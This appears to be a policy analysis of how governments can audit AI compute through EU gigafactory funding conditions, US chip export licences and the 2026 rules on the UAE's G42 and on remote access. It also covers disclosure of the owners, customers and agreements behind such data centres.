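3. General law does not already give the government the evidence it needs about that use.
4. The government can check safety conditions at a cost that is small beside the cost of the project.
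5. Enough good bidders will accept the conditions.
6. Therefore, the government should attach safety conditions, and the right to audit them, to its money.

The Council of the European Union justifies the gigafactories by the needs of the next generation of "frontier AI models", so the EU can hardly deny that large clusters may be used to train such models. Most users will not train them. A start-up that adapts an existing model to read invoices does not pose the dangers of a frontier model, and burdening it with conditions would be wasteful. This is a reason to apply conditions only to training runs above a certain size.

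EuroHPC JU justifies its purchases by saying that they reduce the risk for private investors in very expensive projects, which suggests that public money affects what gets built. Companies might build some of these clusters anyway, in which case the money would make no difference to the danger. The government would then have a weaker duty to attach conditions, but also a much weaker reason to spend the money.

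The AI Act applies to developers whether or not a public contract mentions it, so a second set of model tests under the contract would duplicate existing law, cost money and might produce results that conflict with the AI Office's. The Act's duties for the most capable models fall mainly on the developer, but the data centre operator has its own evidence of how many chips each tenant used, for how long, and who entered the halls. If a developer tells the AI Office that it trained a model on 5,000 chips and the operator's records show 20,000, one of them has to explain the difference. A sensible contract would leave model testing to the AI Office and secure the operator's records, which the Office could compare with what the developer told it.

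**Cost and delay.** Suppose a yearly safety audit, including a test attack on the site, costs €5 million, an invented figure that is probably too high. Over five years, that is €25 million, or about 0.6% of a €4 billion project. Delay could be more expensive, because chips lose value while they sit idle. Auditors can avoid much of this delay by examining the security design during construction, since the site already has to pass a technical audit before payments start.

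Adding conditions now would be slower. Under the tender rules, a consortium that submits a bid accepts the model contract, so the EU would have to change the tender documents while companies are preparing their bids. The EU may do better to wait for the later purchase contracts under the same framework, especially those for the second phase, which will have their own terms, though it would then have to negotiate with a consortium that has already won the tender.

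The concern that bidders will go elsewhere is harder to answer, because a consortium that finds the terms too strict can build without public money, leaving the funder with no audit right at all. Nobody can yet tell from the bids how strict the terms consortia will accept are. On 5 November 2026, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium-sized projects from 12 November to February to give member states time to complete their budget procedures. It also asked for new submissions and discarded everything already in the system, including finished tenders for both sizes of project, which left no valid bids on that day.

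There are signs that companies will accept strict conditions. The tender already requires European leadership, screening of all users and public approval of ownership changes, and some companies want it to go further. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German association of AI companies, wrote in March that consortia in which non-European cloud companies are dominant should not be eligible. Its members might gain from the exclusion of large American rivals, so the letter is not evidence that they would welcome inspectors, but it does suggest that consortia will judge conditions by who bears the burden. A safety condition that applies equally to every bidder puts none of them at a disadvantage in the tender, though the winner may still lose tenants to data centres without such conditions.

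A funder that pays for only a fifth of the machine still has reason to audit the rest, because some kinds of safety can't be divided between the public and private parts of a site. Both parts share the same guards, engineers and network, and a thief who gets into one may be able to reach the other. EuroHPC JU has already accepted this principle for user screening, which also covers capacity that the public does not buy. It could use the same reasoning to ask for site-wide security tests and a list of all training runs above an agreed size.

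The funder has a weaker claim to inspect a private tenant's model, and a tenant with valuable secrets could reasonably refuse. For such a run, the operator could give the auditor the tenant's name, the number of chips and the dates, and leave the contents for the AI Office to examine. A consortium may also divide its project among several sites in one country, and EuroHPC JU then buys the Union's computing time only from the largest. The contract should therefore let auditors visit the smaller sites too, so that a tenant can't avoid an audit by moving its work to one of them.

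## Audit rights that come with export licences

The United States can use a chip export licence to get its inspectors into a foreign data centre that they would otherwise have no legal right to enter. A buyer that cannot get comparable chips elsewhere may accept inspections as a condition of the sale. The supplier state has to settle the terms before delivery, because a buyer that already has the chips has much less reason to admit inspectors.

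The exporter, usually a chip company or a server maker, applies for the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can approve the sale, refuse it or approve it with conditions. American courts can easily reach an exporter in California but not a buyer in the Gulf, so BIS relies on the exporter to get the buyer's agreement to any conditions before anything ships.

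Some licence conditions are much easier to check than others. In January 2026 the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, published terms for chip sales to China. Under one term, an exporter may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships to customers in the United States. BIS can check this from the exporter's sales records without leaving the country. Another term requires the buyer to screen its customers rigorously, so that no barred party uses the chips remotely. Checking this requires access to customer records in China.

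Suppose the firm with 10,000 chips is in the Gulf and bought them under an American licence. Keeping records is a small burden for the firm, but BIS learns nothing from them until it asks to see them. If the firm must also report regularly on its chips, officials can check those reports against the racks when they visit. Without earlier reports, a visit is less useful because officials have no previous claim to test.

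The buyer's agreement may not be enough, since the buyer's government can refuse the inspectors visas or forbid the company to hand over data. A careful supplier state therefore also asks the host state to promise not to block the audit.

### The validated end-user programme

The most detailed public model for such inspections is a programme that no longer exists. BIS had long run a "validated end-user" scheme for trusted companies in China and India. With a rule in the Federal Register (2024), it extended the scheme to data centres in most countries where advanced chips needed a licence. An approved data centre could receive chips without a new licence for each shipment, and in return it accepted continuing checks. The process had eight steps:

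1. The host government gave the Commerce and State Departments assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology.
2. The operator, or a company that wanted to sell to it, applied. The application listed the goods, the current and potential customers, and any dealings with organisations on American blacklists. It also described the security of each building, the network, and how much computing power each use would need.
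3. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed the application. They considered the operator's record and its willingness to accept visits, and could decide that they needed to see the site first.
4. BIS sent an approval letter that named the permitted goods and set conditions, such as a ban on access for people working for blacklisted organisations.
5. Before the first shipment, the exporter obtained a certificate from the operator about the use of the chips and its compliance with the programme.
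6. Twice a year, the operator reported which chips it held, when they had arrived and who had received them, how it was using the computing power, and what each customer was using.
7. BIS periodically reviewed the records and could ask to do so on site.
8. The US government could change, suspend or revoke the approval.

An operator could use the chips only in its own authorised data centres. It could move them between these sites, but needed separate permission to send them abroad. An inspector would therefore know where to look for each chip.

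The programme also produced two sets of records from parties with different interests. The exporter had to give the operator a written list of what it shipped, and both had to keep the list. If an exporter's lists added up to 10,000 chips and the operator's inventory showed 9,900, BIS could ask about the missing hundred without sending anyone abroad. An operator could hide the gap by adding a hundred nonexistent chips to its inventory, and then only a visit would expose it.

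Reports were due twice a year, on 15 July for January to June and on 15 January for July to December. If a chip disappeared on 1 July, BIS might not receive an inventory showing the loss for six and a half months. Operators had to report important changes promptly, but a company that was smuggling chips would be very unlikely to do so.

The right to visit was also limited, because the regulation itself gave officials on-site access only to records. BIS could include a broader right to inspect the site as a condition in the approval letter, so the strength of that right depended on the wording of each letter. The operator had to describe how customers used the computing power, but nothing on the published list required it to report whether anyone had tested the resulting models for dangerous capabilities. Like most export controls, the programme focused on who got the technology, so it would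 have supported an audit of security commitments far better than one of safety commitments.

BIS expected only about ten applications to its data-centre programme. It removed the programme from its regulations effective 19 November 2026, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of the new rules by the law firm Holland & Knight. A supplier state that wants similar rights now has to write them into individual licences or an agreement with the host state.

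Under the programme, if BIS dropped the licence requirement for a type of chip, the operator no longer had to meet the conditions attached to chips it had already received, but its records of those shipments stayed open to review. Any successor programme should include a similar clause. Without one, a supplier state that relaxes its rules may lose the means to find out whether the buyer obeyed the old ones.

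### Chips for G42 and HUMAIN

The United States and the UAE agreed on their framework for AI cooperation in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf, and the Emirati promises about diversion and customer checks date from then. Just before the visit, the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme that sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. But older rules still required a licence for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia (Just Security, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026), so the framework did not release any chips by itself.

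The first large approvals came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised the export of Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN. The approval was probably for 35,000 chips each, although Just Security's wording could also mean 35,000 in total. Just Security describes the quantity as enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. If each company got 35,000, that works out at almost 3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling. If 35,000 was the total, it would be almost 6 kilowatts, which seems too much for chips of this generation.

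Either way, the companies had wanted far more chips. G42 had sought 100,000 a year, and HUMAIN had announced plans for 600,000 over three years.

The Commerce Department made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". That phrase alone would fail most of the tests for a checkable commitment, since it includes no measure, date or penalty. The licences may be much more precise, but BIS generally keeps licence terms confidential, so parliaments, journalists and independent auditors can't check G42 and HUMAIN against them the way BIS can.

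Outsiders know little about deliveries either. HUMAIN received at least some of its chips in December 2025. Before July 2026, G42 had received only what Just Security calls a "first batch", whose size is not public. An auditor would have to ask for that number before checking whether all the chips in the batch are still where they should be.

The inspecting government may also have its own interests. According to Just Security, the approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser, who controls G42, bought a stake worth half a billion dollars in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing does not prove that the purchase influenced the approvals, but it gives other governments a reason to want more than US assurances that G42 is complying.

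### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 calls its compliance system for American chips the Regulated Technology Environment. If an in-house system like this records each chip's location, each administrator's login and each customer's identity, most of the evidence an auditor needs will exist before the inspection.

But G42's description of the system, however detailed, is disclosure. So is what the head of Core42, G42's cloud company, says about it, because his business depends on access to the chips.

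An independent auditor could draw questions from the validated end-user programme, such as whether the system covers every building with American chips and links each customer to the computing power used, and whether someone outside G42 can order a correction. The auditor could then choose 200 serial numbers from the exporter's shipping lists and ask to see those chips the same day, since a good system would find them in minutes.

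BIS could have made G42's exemption from licensing, which began in July 2026, depend on passing such a test, but the rule that created the exemption does not mention the Regulated Technology Environment. If G42 weakened that system, it might break a promise made elsewhere, but it would not breach a condition of the exemption.

### The draft rule of March 2026

In March 2026 the US government considered inspection terms for chip exports worldwide. Under a draft rule, exports of up to 100,000 chips would have required assurances between governments. For exports of up to 200,000, the buyer might also have had to accept visits. The government withdrew the draft the same month.

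The draft was sensible in principle because inspectors are scarce and should spend more time on very large clusters than on small ones. Under its thresholds, the 35,000 chips that G42 probably won in November 2025 would have needed only assurances, while the 500,000 a year in the preliminary Emirati deal would have exceeded both limits. Any future rule with such thresholds would need to count a buyer's total orders over time and across sites, or a company could avoid visits by placing several orders of 90,000.

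### What the July 2026 rule changed

In July 2026, by contrast, BIS gave the UAE more favourable treatment by moving it into Country Group A:5, the export-control category for close American partners, effective 10 July. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, sets out the terms.

The move could have freed every buyer in the country from chip licences. In practice, BIS was enforcing the licence requirement mainly for countries in higher-risk groups, and the UAE had just left those groups. BIS instead kept the requirement for the UAE as a special case and listed the exceptions:

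| Buyer in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced chips? | End of the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None set |
| G42 and Core42 | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | None set |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | Yes, though BIS intends to look on applications favourably | Not applicable |
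| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

An exemption applies only if the company that receives the chips and all their end users are on the approved list, so an approved company can't use it to buy chips for an unapproved one. The rule's effect on cloud computing is less clear, because a customer who rents time over a network never receives a chip and may not count as an end user.

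The exemption also leaves in place the controls in part 744 of the export regulations, so exporters still need licences for certain dangerous uses and certain users, despite G42's place on the list. As a small exception, the UAE's new status lifts some restrictions on goods for missile systems.

For an auditor, the most important difference from the validated end-user programme is in what the exempt companies have to show:

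| | Validated end-user programme | July 2026 exemption for G42 and Core42 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Authorised data centres only | No address given |
| Chips in stock | Report twice a year | No report required |
| Customers | List twice a year | No list required |
| On-site reviews | Operator had to allow them | No such condition |
| Limit on numbers | BIS could set one in the approval letter | None |

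The rule has an address column to help exporters identify the right buyer, but the entries for G42 and Core42 contain only the word "reserved". A note allows listed companies to receive goods at any of their addresses in the UAE, but it refers only to goods shipped under Strategic Trade Authorization, a separate exemption for sensitive goods for which neither company has approval. Exporters may reasonably assume that the same freedom applies to chips, but BIS could have removed the doubt by listing the data centres.

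The government agencies may be even harder to audit. The Emirati armed forces can now buy advanced chips without telling BIS in a licence application what the chips are for. This exemption doesn't cover state-owned companies, contractors or recipients of government grants, so it will sometimes matter a great deal whether the real user of a cluster is a ministry or a company it owns.

Saudi Arabia got no comparable change, so BIS can still attach conditions to each licence for HUMAIN. Eight months after the two companies won their first large approvals together, the United States had much stronger means of checking HUMAIN than of checking the other company.

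### The dispute over oversight

Just Security's article describes the change as "abandoning U.S. oversight." It warns that G42 can buy chips without the security conditions that came with earlier shipments, and that ending the licences also removes the limits they placed on Chinese customers' remote access. It also warns that the US government will have less visibility and legal authority if someone tries to steal model weights in the Gulf. The article found no sign that the UAE had made any new security commitments in return.

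Chris McGuire, who worked on these questions under both Trump and Biden, warned that the UAE would become a back door for China to obtain American technology, according to *川普放寬阿聯AI晶片出口管制 國安鷹派憂中國走後門*, a report in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. He also worried that sales to the Gulf would worsen the shortage of AI chips in the United States. The shortage is a serious objection to the policy, but better inspections would not address it, because honest buyers also use up the supply.

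Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejects this view of the rule. He argues that the UAE's new status will make AI more secure and calls some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). A reasonable case along these lines is that a trusted partner with steady access to American chips has less reason to buy from China and a good deal to lose if it lets chips leak.

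The Commerce Department's case rests mostly on trust in the Emirati authorities. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods and points to the country's close military relationship with the United States. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to stop smuggling networks from exploiting the country's ports and favourable status.

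The rule does not support everything the critics claim. Most Emirati companies still need licences, the controls on dangerous uses and users mostly remain, and the exemption for the two Emirati companies ends after nine months. The exemption also covers only chips that go to, or move within, the UAE, although the Just Security article says that firms like G42 can now build huge data centres "at home and abroad". A G42 project in France or Kenya would come under whatever rules applied there.

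The critics have a stronger case on inspection. The rule still forbids certain uses, but it gives BIS no new way to detect them and removes the point at which BIS used to ask about them. Suppose G42 receives 50,000 chips under the exemption and rents 5,000 to a front company for a barred customer, which may break a rule that is still in force. Under the validated end-user programme, the front company would have appeared on a customer list within months, and an official might have recognised its name. Under the July rule, BIS would need a tip-off, an intelligence report or an admission to find out about the rental.

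An export control officer in the country is a partial remedy at best. The officer can build relationships, hear rumours and ask to visit, but the rule does not oblige G42 to agree. A single office also has to monitor the rest of the trade in sensitive goods through one of the world's busiest commercial hubs.

BIS estimates that the change would lead to about 50 fewer licence applications a year, for all kinds of goods, saving 25 hours of work and $950. Each of those applications would have given BIS a chance to ask where the goods were going and to set conditions.

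It is less clear whether the old conditions still apply to G42's first batch of chips. The July rule doesn't mention them. Just Security treats the licences as no longer relevant, and under the validated end-user programme the conditions would have lapsed once the chips no longer needed a licence. The two governments could avoid an argument over this by confirming in writing that G42 will keep reporting on those chips.

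The governments could agree on reports and visits outside the rule, and may have done so in confidence. Such an agreement could work well between them, but other states and the public would have to trust that it exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also closed part of the gap on remote access with a later rule, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Holland & Knight's summary indicates that UAE buyers still need licences under that rule unless BIS has approved them in advance, so the special treatment of listed companies seems to have survived.

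### Who will own G42

The exemption's expiry date is the next opportunity to restore conditions. In its explanation of the July rule, BIS says G42 and Core42 will have to apply for renewed approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The binding text is stricter. Under it, their exemption expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and it does not mention nationality. G42 would therefore be wise to get the notice even if it became a U.S. company in time.

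BIS does not define "US company", so G42 might satisfy the requirement by registering in Delaware, which takes little time, or might have to sell most of its shares to Americans. EnterpriseAM, a business publication, reported in early November 2026 that export control experts had never seen such a requirement and did not know how seriously to take it. The publication also suggested a middle option, in which G42 would put its most sensitive business under American control with a separate board.

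G42 has been looking for investors, but there is no sign yet of a sale that would settle the matter. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). EnterpriseAM reports that those talks were about a possible majority sale to a US company. Raising billions doesn't necessarily mean giving up control, and G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake.

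G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all applicable requirements. It declined to comment on its corporate plans, and BIS did not respond to the publication's questions.

American ownership would help auditors in some ways. A US court could order an American parent company to produce records it controls, including records kept in Abu Dhabi. That same power would hurt G42's business of selling "sovereign AI" to governments that want to keep control of their data. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" that offer.

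But the building would still be in the UAE whoever owned it, so American officials would still need Emirati consent to enter. If G42 were registered in Delaware but run by the same people from the same offices, it might be no easier to inspect than it is now. If the United States wants site visits, it would do better to ask for them directly than to hope a change of shareholders leads to them.

G42 could instead apply to stay on the list. BIS has to decide within 30 days and then notify the applicant within five days, so G42 should apply by the beginning of March 2027 to be sure of an answer in time. BIS could use the application to ask for a list of data centres, regular inventories and a right to visit. It could also require these for the chips that arrived during the exemption, since the rule does not require G42 to return them or switch them off when the exemption ends.

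BIS would presumably also look at G42's record, as it does when companies apply for Strategic Trade Authorization. It would have little evidence for the previous nine months, because the exemption did not require G42 to report its stock or its customers. BIS would have to rely on exporters' sales figures, whatever its officer in the UAE had learned, and what G42 chose to show it.

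## Disclosure of owners, customers and partners

An inspector who has found every chip may still not know who owns and finances the project and its chips, who uses the computing power, or what the partners have promised each other. Partner transparency is easier to handle if these three questions are kept separate, because a company can answer one freely and keep quiet about the others. G42 (2025) has named OpenAI, Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as the companies working with it on Stargate UAE, but the list does not show what the partners owe each other.

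| Question | Who tells whom | What often stays secret | How a false answer could come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and lenders | Companies tell registers, banks and financial regulators; bidders tell the funder | Small stakes, loans, investors' special rights | Bank files or board minutes point to someone else |
| Users | Customers tell the operator, which tells its chip supplier | Customers' names and the owners behind them | Two suppliers hold different answers from the same operator |
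| Promises between partners | Signatories tell a regulator or parliament, and sometimes the public | Prices, licence conditions, security terms | The other signatory's copy differs |

### Owners and lenders

Most ownership rules have a threshold below which an investor doesn't have to be named. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, filed the prospectus for its share sale, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. EnterpriseAM reports that the prospectus doesn't show how much of the company Gulf investors own, because none holds the 5% at which a company has to name a shareholder. The known Gulf backers include Abu Dhabi's MGX, which co-led a $30 billion funding round in February; Qatar's sovereign fund, QIA; and vehicles linked to two other Abu Dhabi investors, Mubadala and IHC.

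Existing investors expect Anthropic to be worth at least $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, someone could own more than $70 billion of its shares without being named. Three investors from the same country could each own 4%, or 12% together, and also go unnamed. If they had agreed to act together, US rules would treat them as one holder and they would be named. Gulf investors' actual stakes may be much smaller.

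The S-1 exists to protect people who buy shares, so a funder or supplier state with security concerns needs to ask for more information. An investor with a board seat, a veto or a right to see internal reports can have more influence than a passive fund with three times the shares. When Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024, for example, its president, Brad Smith, took a seat on G42's board, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*.

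Company registers usually have a higher threshold. Those in the EU generally record a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, when they hold more than a quarter of it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down on privacy grounds the rule that opened these registers to the general public. Authorities can still consult them, so a gigafactory's public buyers could look up a consortium member's owners more easily than a member of the public could.

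A register may also list only another company as the owner. The Emirati buyer of 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture was an investment vehicle called Aryam Investment 1. An official who saw that name on a licence application would have had to trace at least one more layer of ownership to find the people behind it.

Lenders are a neglected source of evidence. Core42 raised $550 million from HSBC in June, and a bank lending on this scale can insist on answers that a government might struggle to get. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises lenders to secure the right to be told when a data centre's customers, owners or end uses change. A funder could ask for a copy of everything the operator tells its lenders, which would show whether the operator had lied by naming one owner to the bank and another to the government.

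### Customer checks by compute providers

The company that rents out a chip is often the only party that deals directly with the chip's user. Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues therefore proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules.

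A provider can't do any of this for a customer it can't identify, so the scheme depends on "know your customer" checks like those banks make before opening an account. Providers already hold much of the information because they bill their customers. But a provider loses revenue whenever it turns a customer away, so somebody also has to check the provider.

The United States now has a rule that relies on such checks, though only to keep computing power from companies in certain countries. Since 2023, companies headquartered in China had been unable to buy the most advanced American chips lawfully, but they apparently could rent them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose quickly among the world's importers of such chips. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published an interim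 final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it, to stop this use of data centres in third countries.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another of the roughly two dozen listed countries. A subsidiary in Singapore whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing is therefore covered.

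The restriction can apply to a data centre in any foreign country. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as covering data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, but the law firms read it differently. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it applies worldwide and depends on where the customer comes from.

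The check works roughly like this:

1. Before a sale, the supplier asks the data centre how it checks its customers and whether anyone from a listed country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly.
2. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier has to resolve the doubt before it ships.
3. If the answers show that covered companies will get more than the threshold, the supplier applies for a licence, and BIS decides case by case.
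4. If they show less, the supplier can ship without a licence under this control. It keeps the answers on file and warns the data centre that a later change of use may need authorisation.
5. If the data centre later takes on covered customers above the threshold, its operator has to apply, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A supplier that strongly suspects the truth therefore can't protect itself by not asking. But a supplier that asks and gets a convincing lie may well lack knowledge, so the quality of the answers matters.

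The supplier also has to check whom the data centre's direct customers serve. According to Holland & Knight, the rule covers a customer from an unlisted country if the customer trains a model for a Chinese company or provides a model to one. A French software firm with no Chinese owner could therefore count towards the threshold because of a contract that the data centre's operator has never seen.

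### How many chips reach the threshold

Total processing performance, or TPP, is the speed measure that US export rules use for chips. It is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations that a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives:

> 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

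Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 H100s exceed the threshold. The table uses National Law Review's estimates for newer hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

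WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low", and it is low compared with the largest projects. A medium-sized EU gigafactory would have the computing power of 75,000 H100s, so a covered company could cross the threshold with about 1% of the site. But 758 H100s are a modest cluster for training. Running continuously at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would need about a year to do 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

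Aggregate TPP measures how much computing power a customer can access, regardless of how long the customer uses it. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s for three years and stay below the threshold, but would exceed it by renting 800 for a week. It is also unclear whether separate customers' computing power should be added together. Katten writes of computing power provided to "a" company and advises data centres to keep a total for each customer group, while most of the other firms write of "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s, the data centre would exceed the threshold only if their computing power were added together. BIS could settle this after the comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

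The threshold counts chips across "linked data centres", which are separate sites whose network lets them work as a single pool, so operators can't avoid it simply by dividing the chips between buildings. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s to a covered company at each of two linked sites. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but together they provide about 12.7 million, which is over the limit. If the sites worked separately, the operator would be below the limit at both, so an auditor would want to see the network plans as well as the customer list.

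BIS also reads an older control, from 2023, as covering a data centre where a covered company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. If a Chinese company rented 300 of the 500 H100s at a site, this would be far below 12 million TPP, but the supplier would still have needed a licence because the company has 60% of the site. If the same company rented 700 chips from the firm with 10,000, the rental would meet neither test.

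### Deadlines and reports

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind. It is also unclear what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline.

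The deadline could still help an auditor. If an operator with American chips hasn't applied by then, it is in effect claiming to have no covered customers above the threshold, and an auditor can test that claim.

BIS maintains that the 50% test in its older control has applied since 2023, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Many of them had believed in good faith that renting out computing power was lawful, and applying now could draw attention to what they did before. Katten advises companies to speak to a lawyer before reporting anything. That is sensible for the companies, but BIS may learn less than it hoped as a result.

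A supplier doesn't need a licence under the new control if the data centre gives covered companies computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products or videos. The supplier must instead tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power the customer gets and what checks the supplier made. This exception doesn't cover anything that generates text, pictures or software. The same chips can often do both kinds of work, so the report's accuracy depends on the evidence about what actually runs on them. According to Katten, the rule's introduction suggests that recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days, which contradicts the exception.

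Another part of the rule will give BIS more regular information. It requires licences for all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the supplier reports every month. Each report must identify the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the type and number of chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The first reports were due on 1 December 2026. G42's exemption has no such condition, so a supplier using the exemption to ship to an American company in Malaysia must file these reports, but a supplier shipping to G42 in Abu Dhabi does not have to.

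### Does the rule bind G42?

The new data-centre control appears to apply to approved Emirati companies. The control is section 744.24 of the export regulations, and BIS said in July that these companies remain subject to part 744, as Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* and Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* both note. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) states that this includes the new control. This is a law firm's reading, but it fits BIS's statement. WilmerHale adds that there is no exception for data centres that American companies operate, so the control would also cover Microsoft's cloud in G42's buildings.

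If G42 rented 5,000 chips to a front company for a barred Chinese customer, its supplier would now have to ask about G42's customers before the next shipment. G42 could lie, but if it named the front company's real owners or refused to answer, the shipment would stop unless BIS granted a licence or the supplier resolved the doubt.

The remaining weakness is that the answers go to the supplier, which wants to make the sale, and BIS sees them only if it asks. BIS could ask two suppliers of the same data centre for their files and compare them, since an operator that invents customers would have to give both suppliers the same false names to avoid detection. It could also check the named owners against company registers and the customers' payments against the operator's invoices. A customer that rents thousands of chips but has three employees and one source of income may be a front company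 and deserves a closer look.

Akin Gump notes that under the July exemption, purchasers and intermediaries can be companies that BIS has never listed. An auditor should therefore ask for the purchase contract as well as the customer list, to find out who paid for the chips.

The new control also doesn't cover chips in data centres inside the United States, because they have not been exported, according to National Law Review. A covered company that rented 1,000 H100s from Core42 in Abu Dhabi could trigger the licence requirement, but it could rent the same number at Core42's New York site without triggering it.

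In Europe, the rule gives American officials a say in how computing time bought by European taxpayers is used. If the public buyers gave 1% of a gigafactory to a Berlin start-up with a Chinese parent, the consortium might need a licence from the US government. The EU's tender already requires the consortium to screen every user and obey US restrictions on American chips, so one set of customer records could serve both governments. The EU should keep its own copy of those records and its own right to examine them, because the American rule may not last. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has legal authority for the whole rule. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity alone was outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers, which Congress has not passed. A contract can require the same information even if a court rejects the rule, and Katten recommends that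 data centres include rights in their contracts to audit customers and to suspend or end their access.

### What the partners have promised each other

Outsiders know least about the agreements themselves. In the Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit carried, people familiar with the Gulf chip deals declined to describe the security conditions on the approvals for G42 and HUMAIN. Brad Smith said Microsoft had to meet "very strict conditions" for its own chips in the UAE. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that an earlier approval for American companies followed an Emirati promise to invest an unspecified amount in the United States.

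The public record is uneven:

| Agreement | What the public can read |
|---|---|
| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, 2025 | The text of the memorandum |
| US–UAE framework on AI, May 2025 | Official announcements and a summary of some promises |
| US–Saudi memorandum on AI, November 2025 | Mainly announcements and press reports |
| US chip approvals for G42 and HUMAIN | The number of chips, but not the security conditions |
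| EU gigafactories | The regulation and the tender documents |

The secrecy makes official claims hard to assess. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes the UAE's licence-free access to chips as "consistent with" the framework of May 2025, but readers would need the framework's terms to judge this. G42 has announced that the Commerce Department's guidelines cover its compliance system for American chips, which the Bureau could confirm or deny in a sentence. G42 has also announced that it will match in the United States whatever it builds in the UAE, but it gives no measure or date. If an agreement contains a fuller version of this commitment, only the signatories can hold G42 to it.

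American law gives outsiders a way to press for the texts. The Case-Zablocki Act, as amended in 2022, requires the State Department to send Congress the government's international agreements and important non-binding ones, and to publish most of them within 120 days. Classified texts are among the exceptions. A member of Congress who couldn't find the Emirati framework on the department's website could ask which exception applies.

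Even the full text of an agreement may mislead an auditor if the parties have changed its terms in a side letter. The auditor can ask each signatory separately for its copy and a signed statement that no other agreement exists. The two copies should match, and a partner that has since fallen out with the other has little reason to hide a side letter.

### Regulator, legislature or public

Operators have decent commercial reasons for secrecy. A rival that sees a customer list can tell who is about to train a large model, and the next customer can use a published price to bargain. These are reasons to keep the information from competitors, not from a regulator. But a chip supplier that also invests in cloud companies may be a competitor, so operators might answer more frankly if they could send customers' names directly to BIS.

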